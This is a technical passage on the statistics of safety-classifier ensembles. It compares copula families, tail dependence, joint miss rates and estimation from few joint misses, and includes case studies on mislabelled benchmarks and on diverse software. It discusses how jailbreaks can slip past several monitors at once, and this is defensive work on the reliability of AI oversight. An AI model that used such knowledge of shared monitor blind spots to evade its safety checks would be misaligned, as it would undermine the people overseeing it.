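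**Gumbel.** Here the dependence is concentrated among the highest ranks:

C(u₁, u₂) = exp(−[(−ln u₁)^θ + (−ln u₂)^θ]^(1/θ))

Some papers, including one by Frahm and colleagues, write the parameter as 1/θ. This copula describes members that detect the same blatant requests but differ on the subtle ones. When both miss rates equal u, the formula reduces to u raised to the power 2^(1/θ). In the lower tail, λ is therefore zero unless the overlap is complete, and η is 2^(−1/θ).

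Many references give the Gumbel copula's tail dependence coefficient, λ, as 2 − 2^(1/θ), which is the value for its upper tail. An analyst can move that dependence to the lowest scores by replacing every rank with 1 minus the rank. This produces the mirrored Gumbel copula, whose lower-tail λ has the same value. If a classifier's output measures safety and the tester forgets to reverse it, the misses are in the upper tail, and a Gumbel copula that seemed to imply little risk of shared misses is one of the worst cases.

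### The same correlation, very different joint miss rates

A fair comparison of the families gives each the same overall dependence. Kendall's τ is a convenient measure of dependence because it uses only ranks. For two harmful inputs chosen at random, τ is the probability that both members rank them in the same order minus the probability that they rank them in opposite orders. At a τ of 1/3, two members agree on the order of two thirds of the pairs.

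Aich and colleagues give formulas that convert τ into each copula's parameter: ρ = sin(πτ/2) for the Gaussian, θ = 2τ/(1 − τ) for the Clayton and θ = 1/(1 − τ) for the Gumbel. The t copula uses the same ρ as the Gaussian. The table shows the joint miss rate when each member misses 1% of harmful inputs.

| Copula, with τ = 1/3 | Parameter | Joint miss rate | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
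| Independence (τ = 0) | none | 0.01% | 1 time |
| Gumbel | θ = 1.5 | 0.07% | 7 times |
| Gaussian | ρ = 0.5 | 0.13% | 13 times |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | ρ = 0.5 | 0.29% | 29 times |
| Mirrored Gumbel | θ = 1.5 | 0.42% | 42 times |
| Clayton | θ = 1 | 0.50% | 50 times |

Among the dependent pairs, the highest joint miss rate is more than seven times the lowest, although all the pairs have the same overall agreement in how they rank inputs. The miss correlation φ, which depends only on whether each score falls below its threshold, ranges from 0.06 for the Gumbel copula to 0.50 for the Clayton. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of probe and guard-model rankings therefore leaves the joint miss rate of probe and guard model largely undetermined.

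The Gaussian and Clayton copulas still give different joint miss rates when the classifiers' individual miss rates differ. If A misses 1% of harmful inputs and B misses 10%, the joint miss rate is 0.1% under independence and can't exceed 1%. The Gaussian copula gives 0.52% and the Clayton gives 0.92%. Under the Clayton, a developer who already uses A would only reduce the miss rate from 1% to 0.92% by adding B.

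Testing each classifier alone cannot show whether their lowest scores occur together. In *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails*, Riasat (2026) drew 100,000 samples each from a Gaussian copula and a t copula with the same ρ, and gave every variable the same normal distribution. Plots of the individual variables were indistinguishable, yet the t copula produced substantially more joint extremes. Riasat was writing about synthetic data that passes every check on single variables, but the same problem arises when two classifiers each pass a separate evaluation.

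A good overall fit also doesn't settle which copula family is right. Aich and colleagues compared Gaussian, Clayton, Gumbel and Frank copulas for their two cancer models. The Frank copula, a symmetric family with a λ of zero in both tails, fitted best, and the Gaussian did almost as well. But at a τ of 1/3 and miss rates of 1%, a Frank copula gives a joint miss rate of about 0.03%, a quarter of the Gaussian figure. Their measure of fit averages the error over all patients, most of whom have unremarkable scores, so two families can fit equally well overall and still differ fourfold among the lowest scores. Venter and colleagues raise a related problem with the t copula, which forces the two tails to be equally dependent. In a safety test, if members agree strongly about blatant requests, a fitted t copula would tend to overstate their joint misses.

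### Why the deployed threshold matters more than the limit

λ describes what happens as miss rates approach zero, but a deployed classifier has a fixed threshold and a miss rate above zero. The next table gives χ(u) for the same copulas at three miss rates, along with the limit.

| Copula, with τ = 1/3 | χ at 10% | χ at 1% | χ at 0.1% | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (τ = 0) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
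| Gumbel | 26% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gaussian | 32% | 13% | 5.4% | 0 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 38% | 29% | 26% | 0.25 |
| Mirrored Gumbel | 46% | 42% | 41% | 0.41 |
| Clayton | 53% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

Classifiers with a λ of zero can still miss the same inputs far more often than if they were independent. Under the Gaussian copula, B misses 13% of the inputs A misses at a miss rate of 1%, where independence would give 1%. At a miss rate of 0.1%, χ is closer to its limit of zero, but the joint miss rate is 54 times the independent figure, up from 13 times. Two members with a Gaussian copula and a ρ of 0.9 also have a λ of zero, but at a miss rate of 1% they jointly miss 0.54% of harmful inputs, more than the Clayton pair in the table, whose λ is 0.50.

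For a developer, then, the useful number is χ(u) at or near the miss rate of the deployed classifiers. It is also easier to estimate than the limit, which requires extrapolating beyond the joint misses a tester has seen. According to OpenTURNS's *Tail dependence coefficients*, a documentation page for a statistics library, χ(u) also gives some insight into dependence at less extreme levels, where data are more plentiful.

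The limit matters to a developer who plans to tighten thresholds. At a miss rate of 10%, the Gaussian and t copulas are hard to tell apart, with χ at 32% and 38%, but at 0.1% the t pair shares nearly five times as many misses as the Gaussian pair. Cutting each member's miss rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the joint rate about 24-fold under the Gaussian copula and tenfold under the Clayton. That difference could easily decide whether a developer spends money on improving existing members.

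The same table shows why φ measured at one threshold can't be used at another. For the Gaussian pair, φ is 0.33 when each member misses half of all harmful inputs, 0.25 when each misses 10%, 0.12 at 1% and 0.05 at 0.1%. A tester who measured 0.25 at the 10% threshold and used it at 1% would predict a joint miss rate of 0.26%, twice the true figure. For the Clayton pair, φ rises slightly, from 0.47 at 10% to 0.50 at 1%, so the same method would predict a joint miss rate that is a little too low.

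### How a common factor produces tail dependence

The families describe dependence without giving a reason for it. A factor model supplies one. Malevergne and Sornette studied the returns on a stock, which they treated as the sum of a market-wide movement and noise peculiar to that stock:

X = βY + ε

For a safety classifier, X would be the member's score on a harmful input, Y a property of the input that affects every member, β how strongly the member's score responds to Y, and ε everything specific to that member. A disguise that makes a request look innocent to every member would be a very low value of Y.

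Whether such a factor produces tail dependence depends on how extreme its values can be. If Y and ε both follow normal distributions, the scores have a Gaussian copula and λ is zero, however strongly the members respond to the factor. Malevergne and Sornette obtain a positive λ when the factor has a power-law tail, meaning that very extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. If Y and ε both follow Student distributions with ν degrees of freedom, the coefficient between a member and the factor is

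λ = 1 / (1 + (σ/β)^ν)

where σ is the scale of the noise relative to that of the factor.

With power-law tails, an extremely low sum almost always comes from one extremely low term, which here is either the factor or the member's own noise. In the formula, λ is the share of extremely low scores that come from the factor. The same reasoning applies to two members, A and B, that have equal β and σ and separate noise. When A's score is extremely low, B's is too if the factor caused it, but almost certainly not if A's own noise did. So λ between the two members is again 1/(1 + (σ/β)^ν).

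If the factor and the noise are equally strong (σ = β), the correlation between the two members' scores is 0.5 in both the normal and Student versions of the model, provided ν is above 2 in the Student version. However, λ is 0 in the normal version and 0.5 in the Student version. A tester who measured only the correlation couldn't distinguish the two versions.

The relative weight of the two tails matters as well. If the factor has the heavier power-law tail, it is responsible for nearly all extreme lows, and λ rises to 1. If the noise has the heavier tail, λ falls to 0. (Malevergne and Sornette's text gives these two cases the wrong way round, but their general formula implies the version given here.)

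A heavy-tailed model can apply to probes even though their outputs lie between 0 and 1, because squashing a score into that range is an increasing transformation and leaves the copula unchanged. The model requires only that some underlying scale exists on which a few inputs shift every member's score much further than ordinary variation would. A new style of jailbreak that defeats several classifiers at once would cause such a shift. Tail dependence is therefore plausible for safety classifiers, though only measurement can show whether a particular pair has it.

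### Three or more members

With more than two members, the copula takes one argument for each, and the joint miss rate under the veto rule is C(u₁, …, u_k). λ has no single counterpart for these larger ensembles. *Multivariate Tail Coefficients* (2020) compares several proposals, which differ in what they condition on. One, due to Frahm, is the chance that every member's score is extremely low given that at least one is. For two members it equals λ/(2 − λ), so when λ is 0.5, Frahm's coefficient is 0.33. Published coefficients for larger ensembles are therefore directly comparable only if they use the same definition.

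The joint miss rate itself is less ambiguous. The next table adds a third member to the earlier pairs, keeping every miss rate at 1% and giving every pair the same τ of 1/3.

| Copula | Two members miss | Three members miss | Share of the pair's misses that the third catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence (τ = 0) | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 99% |
| Gumbel | 0.07% | 0.007% | 90% |
| Gaussian | 0.13% | 0.04% | 72% |
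| Clayton | 0.50% | 0.34% | 33% |

Under the Clayton copula, ten such members would still jointly miss 0.10% of harmful inputs, a tenth of what one member misses alone.

These figures assume that the whole ensemble follows one family. Without that assumption, tail coefficients for pairs have the same weakness as pairwise correlations. Das and Fasen-Hartmann construct three variables in which every pair has a λ of zero, but whenever two are extreme, the third is too. In the version for low scores, two members score each input independently, and the third, chosen at random, copies the higher of their scores. The copied score is low only if both of the others are low, so whenever two members miss an input, the third misses it as well. If each member misses 1% of inputs, each pair jointly misses 0.022%, about twice the rate if they were independent. All three together also miss 0.022%, about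 220 times the rate if all three were independent.

The problem arises even within the Gaussian family. In another of Das and Fasen-Hartmann's examples, A and B have a correlation of ρ, and C has a correlation of √2 × ρ with each of them. Every pair has a λ of zero, but once ρ reaches about 0.55, the joint miss rate of all three shrinks no faster than that of A and B alone. When ρ is 0.6, C's correlation with each of the others is about 0.85. If A and B both score h standard deviations below their averages, C's expected score is 1.06h standard deviations below its own average. As the thresholds fall, C eventually misses nearly everything that A and B both miss. C is almost an average of A and B, and a developer could easily add such a classifier to an ensemble by training it on the combined outputs of two existing ones.

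Das and Fasen-Hartmann also work out the worst case when a tester knows only that λ is zero for every pair in an ensemble. The chance that C misses an input that A and B both miss may still approach 1 as the thresholds fall, even if the copula is known to be Gaussian. To rule this out, the tester needs evidence from all three members together that, for each pair, the share of joint misses that the third member also misses goes to zero.

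## Estimating tail dependence when joint misses are few

Joint misses by good classifiers are scarce even in large tests. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 harmful inputs past two classifiers that each miss 1%. If the misses are independent, the expected number of joint misses is 0.1. If the scores follow one of the copulas compared above, with a Kendall's τ of 1/3, the expected number is 0.7 for the Gumbel, 1.3 for the Gaussian and 5 for the Clayton. Under the Gaussian copula, 27% of such tests would produce no joint misses, so finding none is weak evidence that the classifiers miss different inputs.

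### What a count of joint misses can support

The tester can estimate the joint miss rate at the deployed thresholds by dividing the number of joint misses by the number of harmful inputs, without fitting a copula. The estimate should come with a confidence interval. For small counts the usual choice is the exact interval that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If x of n inputs are joint misses, the lower limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which x or more would occur with a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. The interval is based on the binomial distribution itself instead of the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when x is small.

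| Joint misses in 10,000 harmful inputs | Estimated joint miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0.037% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.006% to 0.088% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 50 | 0.50% | 0.37% to 0.66% |

When there are no joint misses, a tester usually wants only an upper bound. The 95% bound is the rate p at which a clean result would have a probability of 5%:

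(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If two classifiers have no joint misses in 1,000 harmful inputs, the upper bound on their joint miss rate is about 0.3%. That is 30 times the 0.01% rate expected if each misses 1% of inputs independently. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 inputs with no joint miss, or about 47,000 with one. Three such classifiers would have a joint miss rate of one in a million under independence, and supporting a bound that low takes about three million inputs with no joint miss.

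Even these numbers are optimistic. If the true joint miss rate is exactly 0.01%, a test of 30,000 inputs produces three joint misses on average, and it produces none only about one time in twenty. A tester can expect to show that the rate is below a given bound only if the true rate is well below it.

An estimate's precision depends more on the number of joint misses than on the number of inputs. Estimating the joint miss rate to within about 20% takes roughly 96 joint misses. For the Gaussian pair, whose joint miss rate is 0.13%, that requires about 74,000 harmful inputs.

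Yang's counts for language-model judges show that a smaller test can detect overlap in misses but can't measure it precisely. Six of the 560 harmful actions got past both GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, which gives an interval of 0.4% to 2.3% for the joint miss rate. If their misses were independent, the rate would be 0.15%, so chance is a poor explanation for the overlap. Haiku missed six of the eight actions that GPT-5.5 missed, but the interval for that share runs from 35% to 97%. Two actions got past the rule filter and all four judges, and the interval for that rate runs from 0.04% to 1.3%, a thirtyfold range.

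All these intervals assume that the inputs are independent draws, which is rarely true of harmful prompts. A test set may contain 30,000 prompts built from 300 jailbreak templates. If a template tends to get past both classifiers or neither, the effective sample size is closer to 300 than 30,000, and observing no joint misses supports an upper bound on the joint miss rate closer to 1% than 0.01%.

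Medical researchers face the same problem when patients return for repeat tests. *Sandwich-adjusted Bayesian copula inference and model checks for joint laboratory extremes* (Aich, Murshed and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often two blood measurements are both unusually high. In the paper's simulations, 95% intervals that ignored repeat visits and treated the ranks as known contained the true joint rate 80% to 94% of the time. Intervals built by resampling whole patients, with each patient's visits kept together, contained it 94% to 96% of the time. A safety tester could resample whole templates in the same way.

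### The empirical χ(u) and the width of the tail

To estimate χ(u) from scores, a tester lists the k harmful inputs that score lowest for each member, with a separate list per member and k equal to n times u. The estimate is the number of inputs on both lists divided by k. With 10,000 inputs and a u of 1%, each list has 100 inputs. If 13 appear on both, the estimate of χ(1%) is 13%.

The same calculation estimates λ if u is small, but the tester has to decide how small. Garcin and Nicolas (2023) derived formulas for the estimate's bias and variance in *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient*. The bias is χ(u) − λ, because the tester measures dependence at u instead of at the limit. The variance is σ²(u)/(nu²), where σ² depends on the copula. The table applies their variance formula to two of the earlier copulas, with 10,000 harmful inputs. The standard errors in the last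 row are rough because the formula assumes a large sample.

| Width of the tail, u | Inputs on each list | Gaussian, λ = 0: expected estimate and standard error | Clayton, λ = 0.50: expected estimate and standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 32% ± 1 | 53% ± 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 13% ± 3 | 50% ± 4 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 5% ± 7 | 50% ± 14 |

A wide tail includes many inputs with fairly ordinary scores, which bias the estimate, while a narrow tail leaves so few inputs that the estimate depends mostly on chance. Of the three widths, the 10% tail has the smallest typical error for the Clayton pair (3 percentage points) but the largest for the Gaussian pair (32 points), where the narrowest tail is best. The best width therefore depends on the copula, which the tester is trying to learn.

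Researchers have proposed several ways to choose k. The plateau method, which Frahm and colleagues used in their simulations, estimates λ for every possible k, smooths the estimates and averages them over the first stretch where they stay roughly level. With 1,000 inputs, that stretch covers 31 consecutive values of k. If there is no such stretch, the estimate is zero. Garcin and Nicolas instead fit a Clayton or Gumbel copula to the extreme observations alone, use it to calculate the expected error at each tail width, and choose the width with the smallest error. In their simulations the two methods performed about equally well, and both usually did better than fixing the tail at 1% or 2% in advance.

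A developer who wants to know χ at the deployed thresholds can avoid the bias by setting u to the members' actual miss rate. The only remaining error is variance, which more data will reduce.

### How well the estimators of λ perform

Frahm and colleagues compared several estimators on simulated data. They state most of their methods for the highest values, but reversing the ranks makes them apply to misses. One is the empirical χ(u) with the plateau method. Another is a logarithmic variant,

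λ̂ = 2 − ln q / ln(1 − u)

where q is the share of inputs that neither member places in its lowest fraction u. Under independence q is (1 − u)², so the estimate is zero at every width, whereas χ(u) equals u. A third estimator, which Capéraà, Fougères and Genest proposed, needs no threshold because it averages over all the inputs. It assumes that the data follow an extreme-value copula, a class that describes the maxima of large batches and includes the Gumbel.

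The remaining methods fit a copula. The tester converts each member's scores to ranks, finds the copula parameter that makes those ranks most probable, and calculates λ from it. The fit can use all the inputs or, with a Clayton copula, only those in the lower tail. Converting the scores with fitted normal distributions instead of ranks can hide tail dependence. When Frahm and colleagues did this to 3,000 pairs with strong tail dependence, nearly all visible sign of the dependence disappeared.

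Each setting had 1,000 simulated data sets of 250, 1,000 or 5,000 pairs, always with a τ of 1/3. The table shows results for a distribution with a λ of zero and a t distribution with a λ of 0.44.

| Estimator | λ = 0: average estimate with 250, 1,000 and 5,000 pairs | λ = 0.44: average estimate and standard deviation with 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| t copula fitted to all pairs | 0.16, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.44 ± 0.02 |
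| Clayton copula fitted to the tail | 0.23, 0.17, 0.12 | 0.56 ± 0.12 |
| Empirical χ(u) with plateau | 0.36, 0.31, 0.24 | 0.46 ± 0.05 |
| Logarithmic variant with plateau | 0.31, 0.29, 0.26 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| Capéraà, Fougères and Genest | 0.36, 0.36, 0.36 | 0.45 ± 0.02 |

Every method gave substantial estimates of tail dependence where there was none. More data improved some estimates slowly and others not at all. With 5,000 pairs, the Capéraà estimator's error was 34 times its standard deviation, so a tester who looked only at the spread of the estimates would have been confident in a wrong answer. Garcin and Nicolas found the same problem with Gaussian data, and it grew worse as the correlation increased.

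Fitting the correct copula gave the most accurate estimates, as the t copula did on t data. But the choice of copula family partly determines the estimate in advance. A Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1 always gives a λ of zero, while a t copula always gives a positive λ, which explains the 0.17 in the first row. Frahm and colleagues also fitted a slightly wrong Gumbel copula to another distribution, also with a λ of 0.44. The estimate was 0.39 at all three sample sizes, and at 5,000 pairs that error was five standard deviations.

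Frahm and colleagues suggest that a parametric fit may still be preferable when there are only 250 pairs, because the other estimates vary too much. They also advise applying several estimators to the same data and testing for tail dependence before estimating it.

### Why no finite sample proves that λ is above zero

A statistical test can make tail dependence more or less plausible but cannot prove it. Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions. Seventy per cent of the points came from a distribution with a correlation of 0.5, and the rest from one with a higher average on both variables and a correlation of 0.9. Any such mixture has a λ of zero, yet the plot resembled that of a Gumbel copula with a λ of 0.64, and the estimates of λ were nearly the same at every threshold. A safety test that pools ordinary harmful requests with jailbreaks could easily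 produce such a mixture.

A larger sample would not remove the difficulty. Among 10,000 harmful inputs, the chance that any falls in the lowest millionth of A's scores is about 1%, but λ depends entirely on how the members' ranks match at such levels and below. For two members with a Gaussian copula and a positive correlation, λ is 0. Re-pairing the ranks of only the inputs in the lowest millionth for both members, lowest with lowest and so on upwards, would raise it to 1. Re-pairing the ranks of such inputs at random for the Clayton pair would lower λ from 0.5 to 0. Neither change would alter either member's own distribution of scores, and at least 99 in 100 samples of 10,000 would be unchanged.

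Any estimate of λ therefore relies on the pattern at observable levels continuing below them. Formal tests rely on this too, often through an estimate of η, the coefficient that describes how fast joint misses vanish. To estimate η, the tester takes the higher of the two members' ranks for each input. That value is below u only when both ranks are, which has probability C(u, u), or roughly u^(1/η) when u is near zero. If w₁ to w_m are the m lowest of these values and w_(m+1) is the next, then η is approximately the average of ln(w_(m+1)/w_j) over j from 1 to m.

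The standard error is about η/√m. An estimate of 0.75 from the 25 lowest values has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 1.04, which includes both 1/2, the value under independence, and 1, the value that tail dependence requires.

A few odd inputs can also distort the estimate of η. Dutang, Goegebeur and Guillou (2014), in *Robust and bias-corrected estimation of the coefficient of tail dependence*, simulated samples of 100 pairs and added one or two that were more extreme than all the others on both variables. These additions clearly worsened the standard maximum-likelihood estimate. An alternative estimator, which gives less weight to observations that are improbable under the fitted model, was affected less. Their model excludes an η of 1, so it assumes λ is zero and measures how fast joint misses vanish. In safety testing, the reduced weight would usefully discount a mislabelled input, but it would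 also discount a genuine new jailbreak.

### Checking a fitted copula against the count

A tester can check a fitted copula by comparing the joint miss rate it predicts with the observed rate. Aich and colleagues ran an equivalent check on two blood measurements from 107,387 emergency-department patients. Both measurements exceeded their 95th percentiles in 430 patients, or 4.00 per 1,000, compared with 2.46 under independence. Of eight copula families, the Student t had the best overall fit by a standard criterion, but it overstated the joint rate by 33%. A mirrored Clayton had the worst overall fit but overstated the rate by only 4%. The Gaussian understated it by 18%.

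They then simulated data of the same size from two known copulas that were not among the six candidates. The criterion selected the t copula in at least 98% of the simulations. At the 95th percentile, the selected family gave the closest estimate of the true joint rate in only seven of 2,000 simulations for one copula and one of 2,000 for the other.

Comparing the fitted rate with the count detects such errors only when joint events are plentiful. With about 450 joint events, the comparison flagged the wrong model in more than 80% of simulations. With about 32, it flagged the wrong model in 4% or 5%, the rate at which it should flag a correct model by chance. With about one, it flagged a correct model in 12% to 23% of simulations. The comparison is therefore unlikely to detect a wrong copula in a safety test with only a handful of joint misses.

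### Tied scores and yes-or-no verdicts

Yes-or-no verdicts fix C at only one point, so Sklar's theorem no longer guarantees a unique copula, and every copula that passes through that point fits equally well. In the earlier example, two members each miss 1% of harmful inputs and jointly miss 0.406%. If a developer tightens the thresholds until each member misses 0.1%, the original verdicts are consistent with any new joint miss rate from zero to 0.1%.

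Coarse scores cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose two judges grade harm from 1 to 10 and both give the lowest grade to the same 4% of harmful inputs. They overlap completely at a u of 4%, but the grades contain no information about χ at 1%. Software that breaks ties at random will still return an estimate of about 25%, only because it selects a random quarter of the tied inputs for each judge.

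Ties do less harm when the scale is fine-grained. In the emergency-department data, 99.7% of the values occurred more than once because laboratories round their results. Breaking the ties at random instead of giving tied values their average rank lowered the t copula's joint rate only from 5.34 to 5.33 per 1,000.

Analysts who have only verdicts often use the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each member has a hidden score, that the two hidden scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, and that a member misses an input when its hidden score falls below a threshold. The miss rates fix the thresholds, and the tetrachoric correlation is the ρ that reproduces the joint miss rate:

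joint miss rate = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(p₁), Φ⁻¹(p₂))

For the members in the example, ρ is about 0.82, although φ is 0.4. An analyst who put φ into a Gaussian copula in place of ρ would predict a joint miss rate of 0.09%, about a fifth of the true rate. The tetrachoric correlation has the advantage of staying the same when the thresholds move, provided the hidden scores are Gaussian, whereas φ shrinks as misses become rarer.

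That proviso can't be tested with only one pair of members, because once the miss rates are known, the table has a single free number, and some value of ρ will always match it. The t and Clayton copulas could match it too. When each member misses 0.1%, the Gaussian copula with ρ at 0.82 predicts a joint miss rate of 0.029%, while a Clayton copula fitted to the same table predicts 0.040%. With three or more members, the proviso can be tested, because the pairwise correlations then predict how often all the members miss together.

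### How wrong labels created a tail of joint failures

Chen applied this test to the 67 language models described earlier, and the result is a reason for caution when counting rare joint failures. A program had graded the models' answers to 330 mathematics questions against reference answers, and had marked every model wrong on the same 17 questions (5.2%).

Chen then calculated how many such questions to expect from the pairwise correlations. A Gaussian copula with the average φ of 0.53 predicted 0.16%. The observed rate was 32 times that, a gap Chen attributed to using the wrong kind of correlation. Using the average tetrachoric correlation instead gave 2.1%, and using a separate tetrachoric correlation for each pair gave the 2.3% reported earlier. The observed rate was more than twice both tetrachoric predictions.

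Chen concluded that every model failed the same small set of questions, a pattern that no pairwise correlation could represent. In other tests, similar groups made up 13 of 298 harder mathematics problems, 5 of 63 programming problems, and 10 of 79 science questions asked without multiple-choice options.

In September 2026, Chen published a correction on the project's page, *When every model is wrong at once, no ensemble can win* (2026). An audit had traced all 17 mathematics questions to errors in the evaluation. In 16 cases the grading was defective, with reference answers such as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match. In the remaining case, the evaluation had cut an answer short. The corrected count is 0 of 330.

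Most of the other questions that every model missed also disappeared after the audit. None remained in the harder mathematics set or the programming set. Most of the ten science questions were unanswerable without their answer options. Of the 54 science questions that Chen judged well posed, none was missed by every model under the main grading rule, though four were under a stricter rule that required all five AI graders to accept an answer. Every model still missed one of the 124 questions in a general-knowledge test, and independent raters considered that question ambiguous.

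The correction removes the evidence given earlier that pairwise correlations underestimate how often leading models all fail together. Chen's proof that pairwise correlations can underestimate this still holds. The corrected data also do not rule out universal failures, since zero in 330 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.9%.

Chen's original 95% interval started at 3.0% and so excluded the corrected rate of zero. A confidence interval accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for wrong labels. A better copula could not have helped either. Chen writes that the pattern "identifies a common mode, not its cause", and only reading the questions revealed the cause.

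When joint misses are few, a handful of wrong labels can produce all the apparent tail dependence. The risk grows as classifiers improve, because good classifiers agree on mislabelled inputs. Suppose classifiers A and B miss harmful inputs independently, but 0.1% of the inputs labelled harmful are actually harmless and both classifiers rightly pass them. If each misses 1% of the truly harmful inputs, B will appear to miss about 10% of the inputs A misses, and ten in eleven of the apparent joint misses will be labelling errors. If each misses only 0.1%, the overlap rises to about 50%, and nearly all the apparent joint misses are labelling errors. A tester who sees the overlap grow as the thresholds tighten could mistake these errors for strong tail dependence.

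Careful labelling in advance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 programming problems and kept 500 for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that faults remained, and the company later audited 138 problems that one of its models did not consistently solve. Focusing an audit on failures would suit joint misses too.

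Gorbett and colleagues found a way to confirm some shared errors without labels. They paired claims so that exactly one of each pair was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check confirmed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset and method. It cannot detect cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. To use it, a safety tester would need pairs of requests in which exactly one is harmful, and constructing those takes the same human judgement as labelling.

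### Whether anyone has measured this for safety classifiers

A search of arXiv found no study that fits a copula to safety classifiers' scores or estimates their tail coefficients, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest match was a cancer study by Aich and colleagues, which uses an upper tail coefficient for patients whom both the clinical and the genetic model rate as extremely high-risk, and a lower one for patients whom both rate as extremely low-risk. The closest work on language models was Chen's, which uses tetrachoric correlations to describe right and wrong answers to test questions. Yang, Kohli, and Gorbett and colleagues also used verdicts rather than scores.

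A first study would need two members' scores on the same harmful inputs, with checked labels. For a pair like the Gaussian one above, about 3,000 inputs would be enough to estimate the joint miss rate to within 20% at thresholds where each member misses 10%. The Gaussian and t copulas would be hard to tell apart at those thresholds because their expected joint misses are similar, about 97 and 114. When each member misses 1%, the t pair's joint miss rate is more than twice the Gaussian pair's, but 3,000 inputs would yield only about nine joint misses for the t pair and four for the Gaussian.

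## Why separately built classifiers miss the same inputs

One might expect two classifiers to miss the same input only by chance if their teams worked without contact and used different data and methods. Engineers once hoped that separately written versions of ordinary software would also rarely fail together, and by the 1980s some makers of aircraft and railway signals were running such versions side by side. The Airbus A310, for instance, used two programs to control its slats and flaps.

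### Some inputs are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why separately built programs fail on the same inputs even when the teams share nothing. They treated building a program as drawing one at random from all the versions that programmers might write to the same specification. For an input x, θ(x) is the share of those versions that fail on x. For safety classifiers, θ(x) is the difficulty of a harmful input x, meaning the chance that a randomly drawn classifier misses it.

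Two separately built classifiers are two independent draws. On a given input x, both miss with probability θ(x)², and learning that one missed x doesn't change the chance that the other did. The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all harmful inputs. By the definition of variance, that average is

joint miss rate = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ, and so the miss rate of a typical classifier. The first term is the rate that multiplication predicts. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every harmful input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint misses more common than multiplication predicts, however carefully the developer keeps the teams apart.

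Suppose that 1% of harmful inputs have a θ of 0.9 and the rest have a θ of 0.001.

| | Hard inputs (1%) | Other inputs (99%) | All harmful inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member misses | 90% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Two members both miss | 81% | 0.0001% | 0.81% |
| Three members all miss | 73% | 0.0000001% | 0.73% |

Multiplying the two miss rates would give 0.01%, about an eightieth of the true joint rate, because a miss by A is strong evidence that the input is hard. Only 1% of harmful inputs are hard, but 90% of the inputs that A misses are hard, and B misses 90% of those too.

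In this model the miss correlation φ is Var(θ)/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.81 here. The misses are correlated because difficulty varies between inputs, and high average difficulty alone would not produce a correlation. If every harmful input had a θ of 0.5, each classifier would miss half of them, but the misses would be independent.

For k members, the joint miss rate is the average of θᵏ, so the benefit of a third member depends on how difficulty is spread across inputs. In the earlier example, two members each miss 1% of harmful inputs and have a φ of 0.4, which gives a joint miss rate of 0.41%. If about 2.5% of harmful inputs have a θ of 0.41 and no member ever misses the rest, a third member cuts the joint rate to 0.16%. Under the beta-factor model, a third member barely reduces it.

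Majority voting does worse than the veto rule on hard inputs. When θ is above 0.5, most members are wrong, so adding members makes a wrong majority more likely. In the example above, a majority vote of three classifiers misses 0.97% of harmful inputs, barely better than one classifier alone.

The formula describes the average over all the pairs a developer might end up with, so a developer with a finished pair still has to test that pair. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two particular versions may fail on entirely separate inputs, even if they come from a population whose versions fail independently on average.

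### Different methods can find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both teams draw from the same population. If one team trains a probe and the other writes instructions for a judge, they draw from different ones. Littlewood and Miller generalised the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the joint miss rate becomes

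joint miss rate = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when inputs hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Joint misses are then rarer than under independence.

Suppose 1% of harmful inputs are hard for probes and 1% are hard for judges, with the same values of θ as before. The joint miss rate matches the independent figure only if one in a hundred of the inputs that are hard for probes is also hard for judges. If the two groups don't overlap at all, the joint miss rate is 0.002%, a fifth of the independent figure. If half of each group is also hard for the other method, the rate is 0.41%, about 41 times the independent figure. A developer who makes two methods mostly different may therefore still be far from independence.

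The data closest to a safety test come from people searching for bugs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses an experiment with students who had trained in railway signalling. Twenty-seven of them read program code and 36 ran functional tests, and each person looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. For each method, the share of people who missed a fault is an estimate of how hard that fault was to find.

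In the second program, the methods had quite different weaknesses. Fifteen percent of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another. The table gives the average share of faults that each combination would miss, assuming people search independently.

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
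| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, by multiplication | 19.4% | 21.7% |

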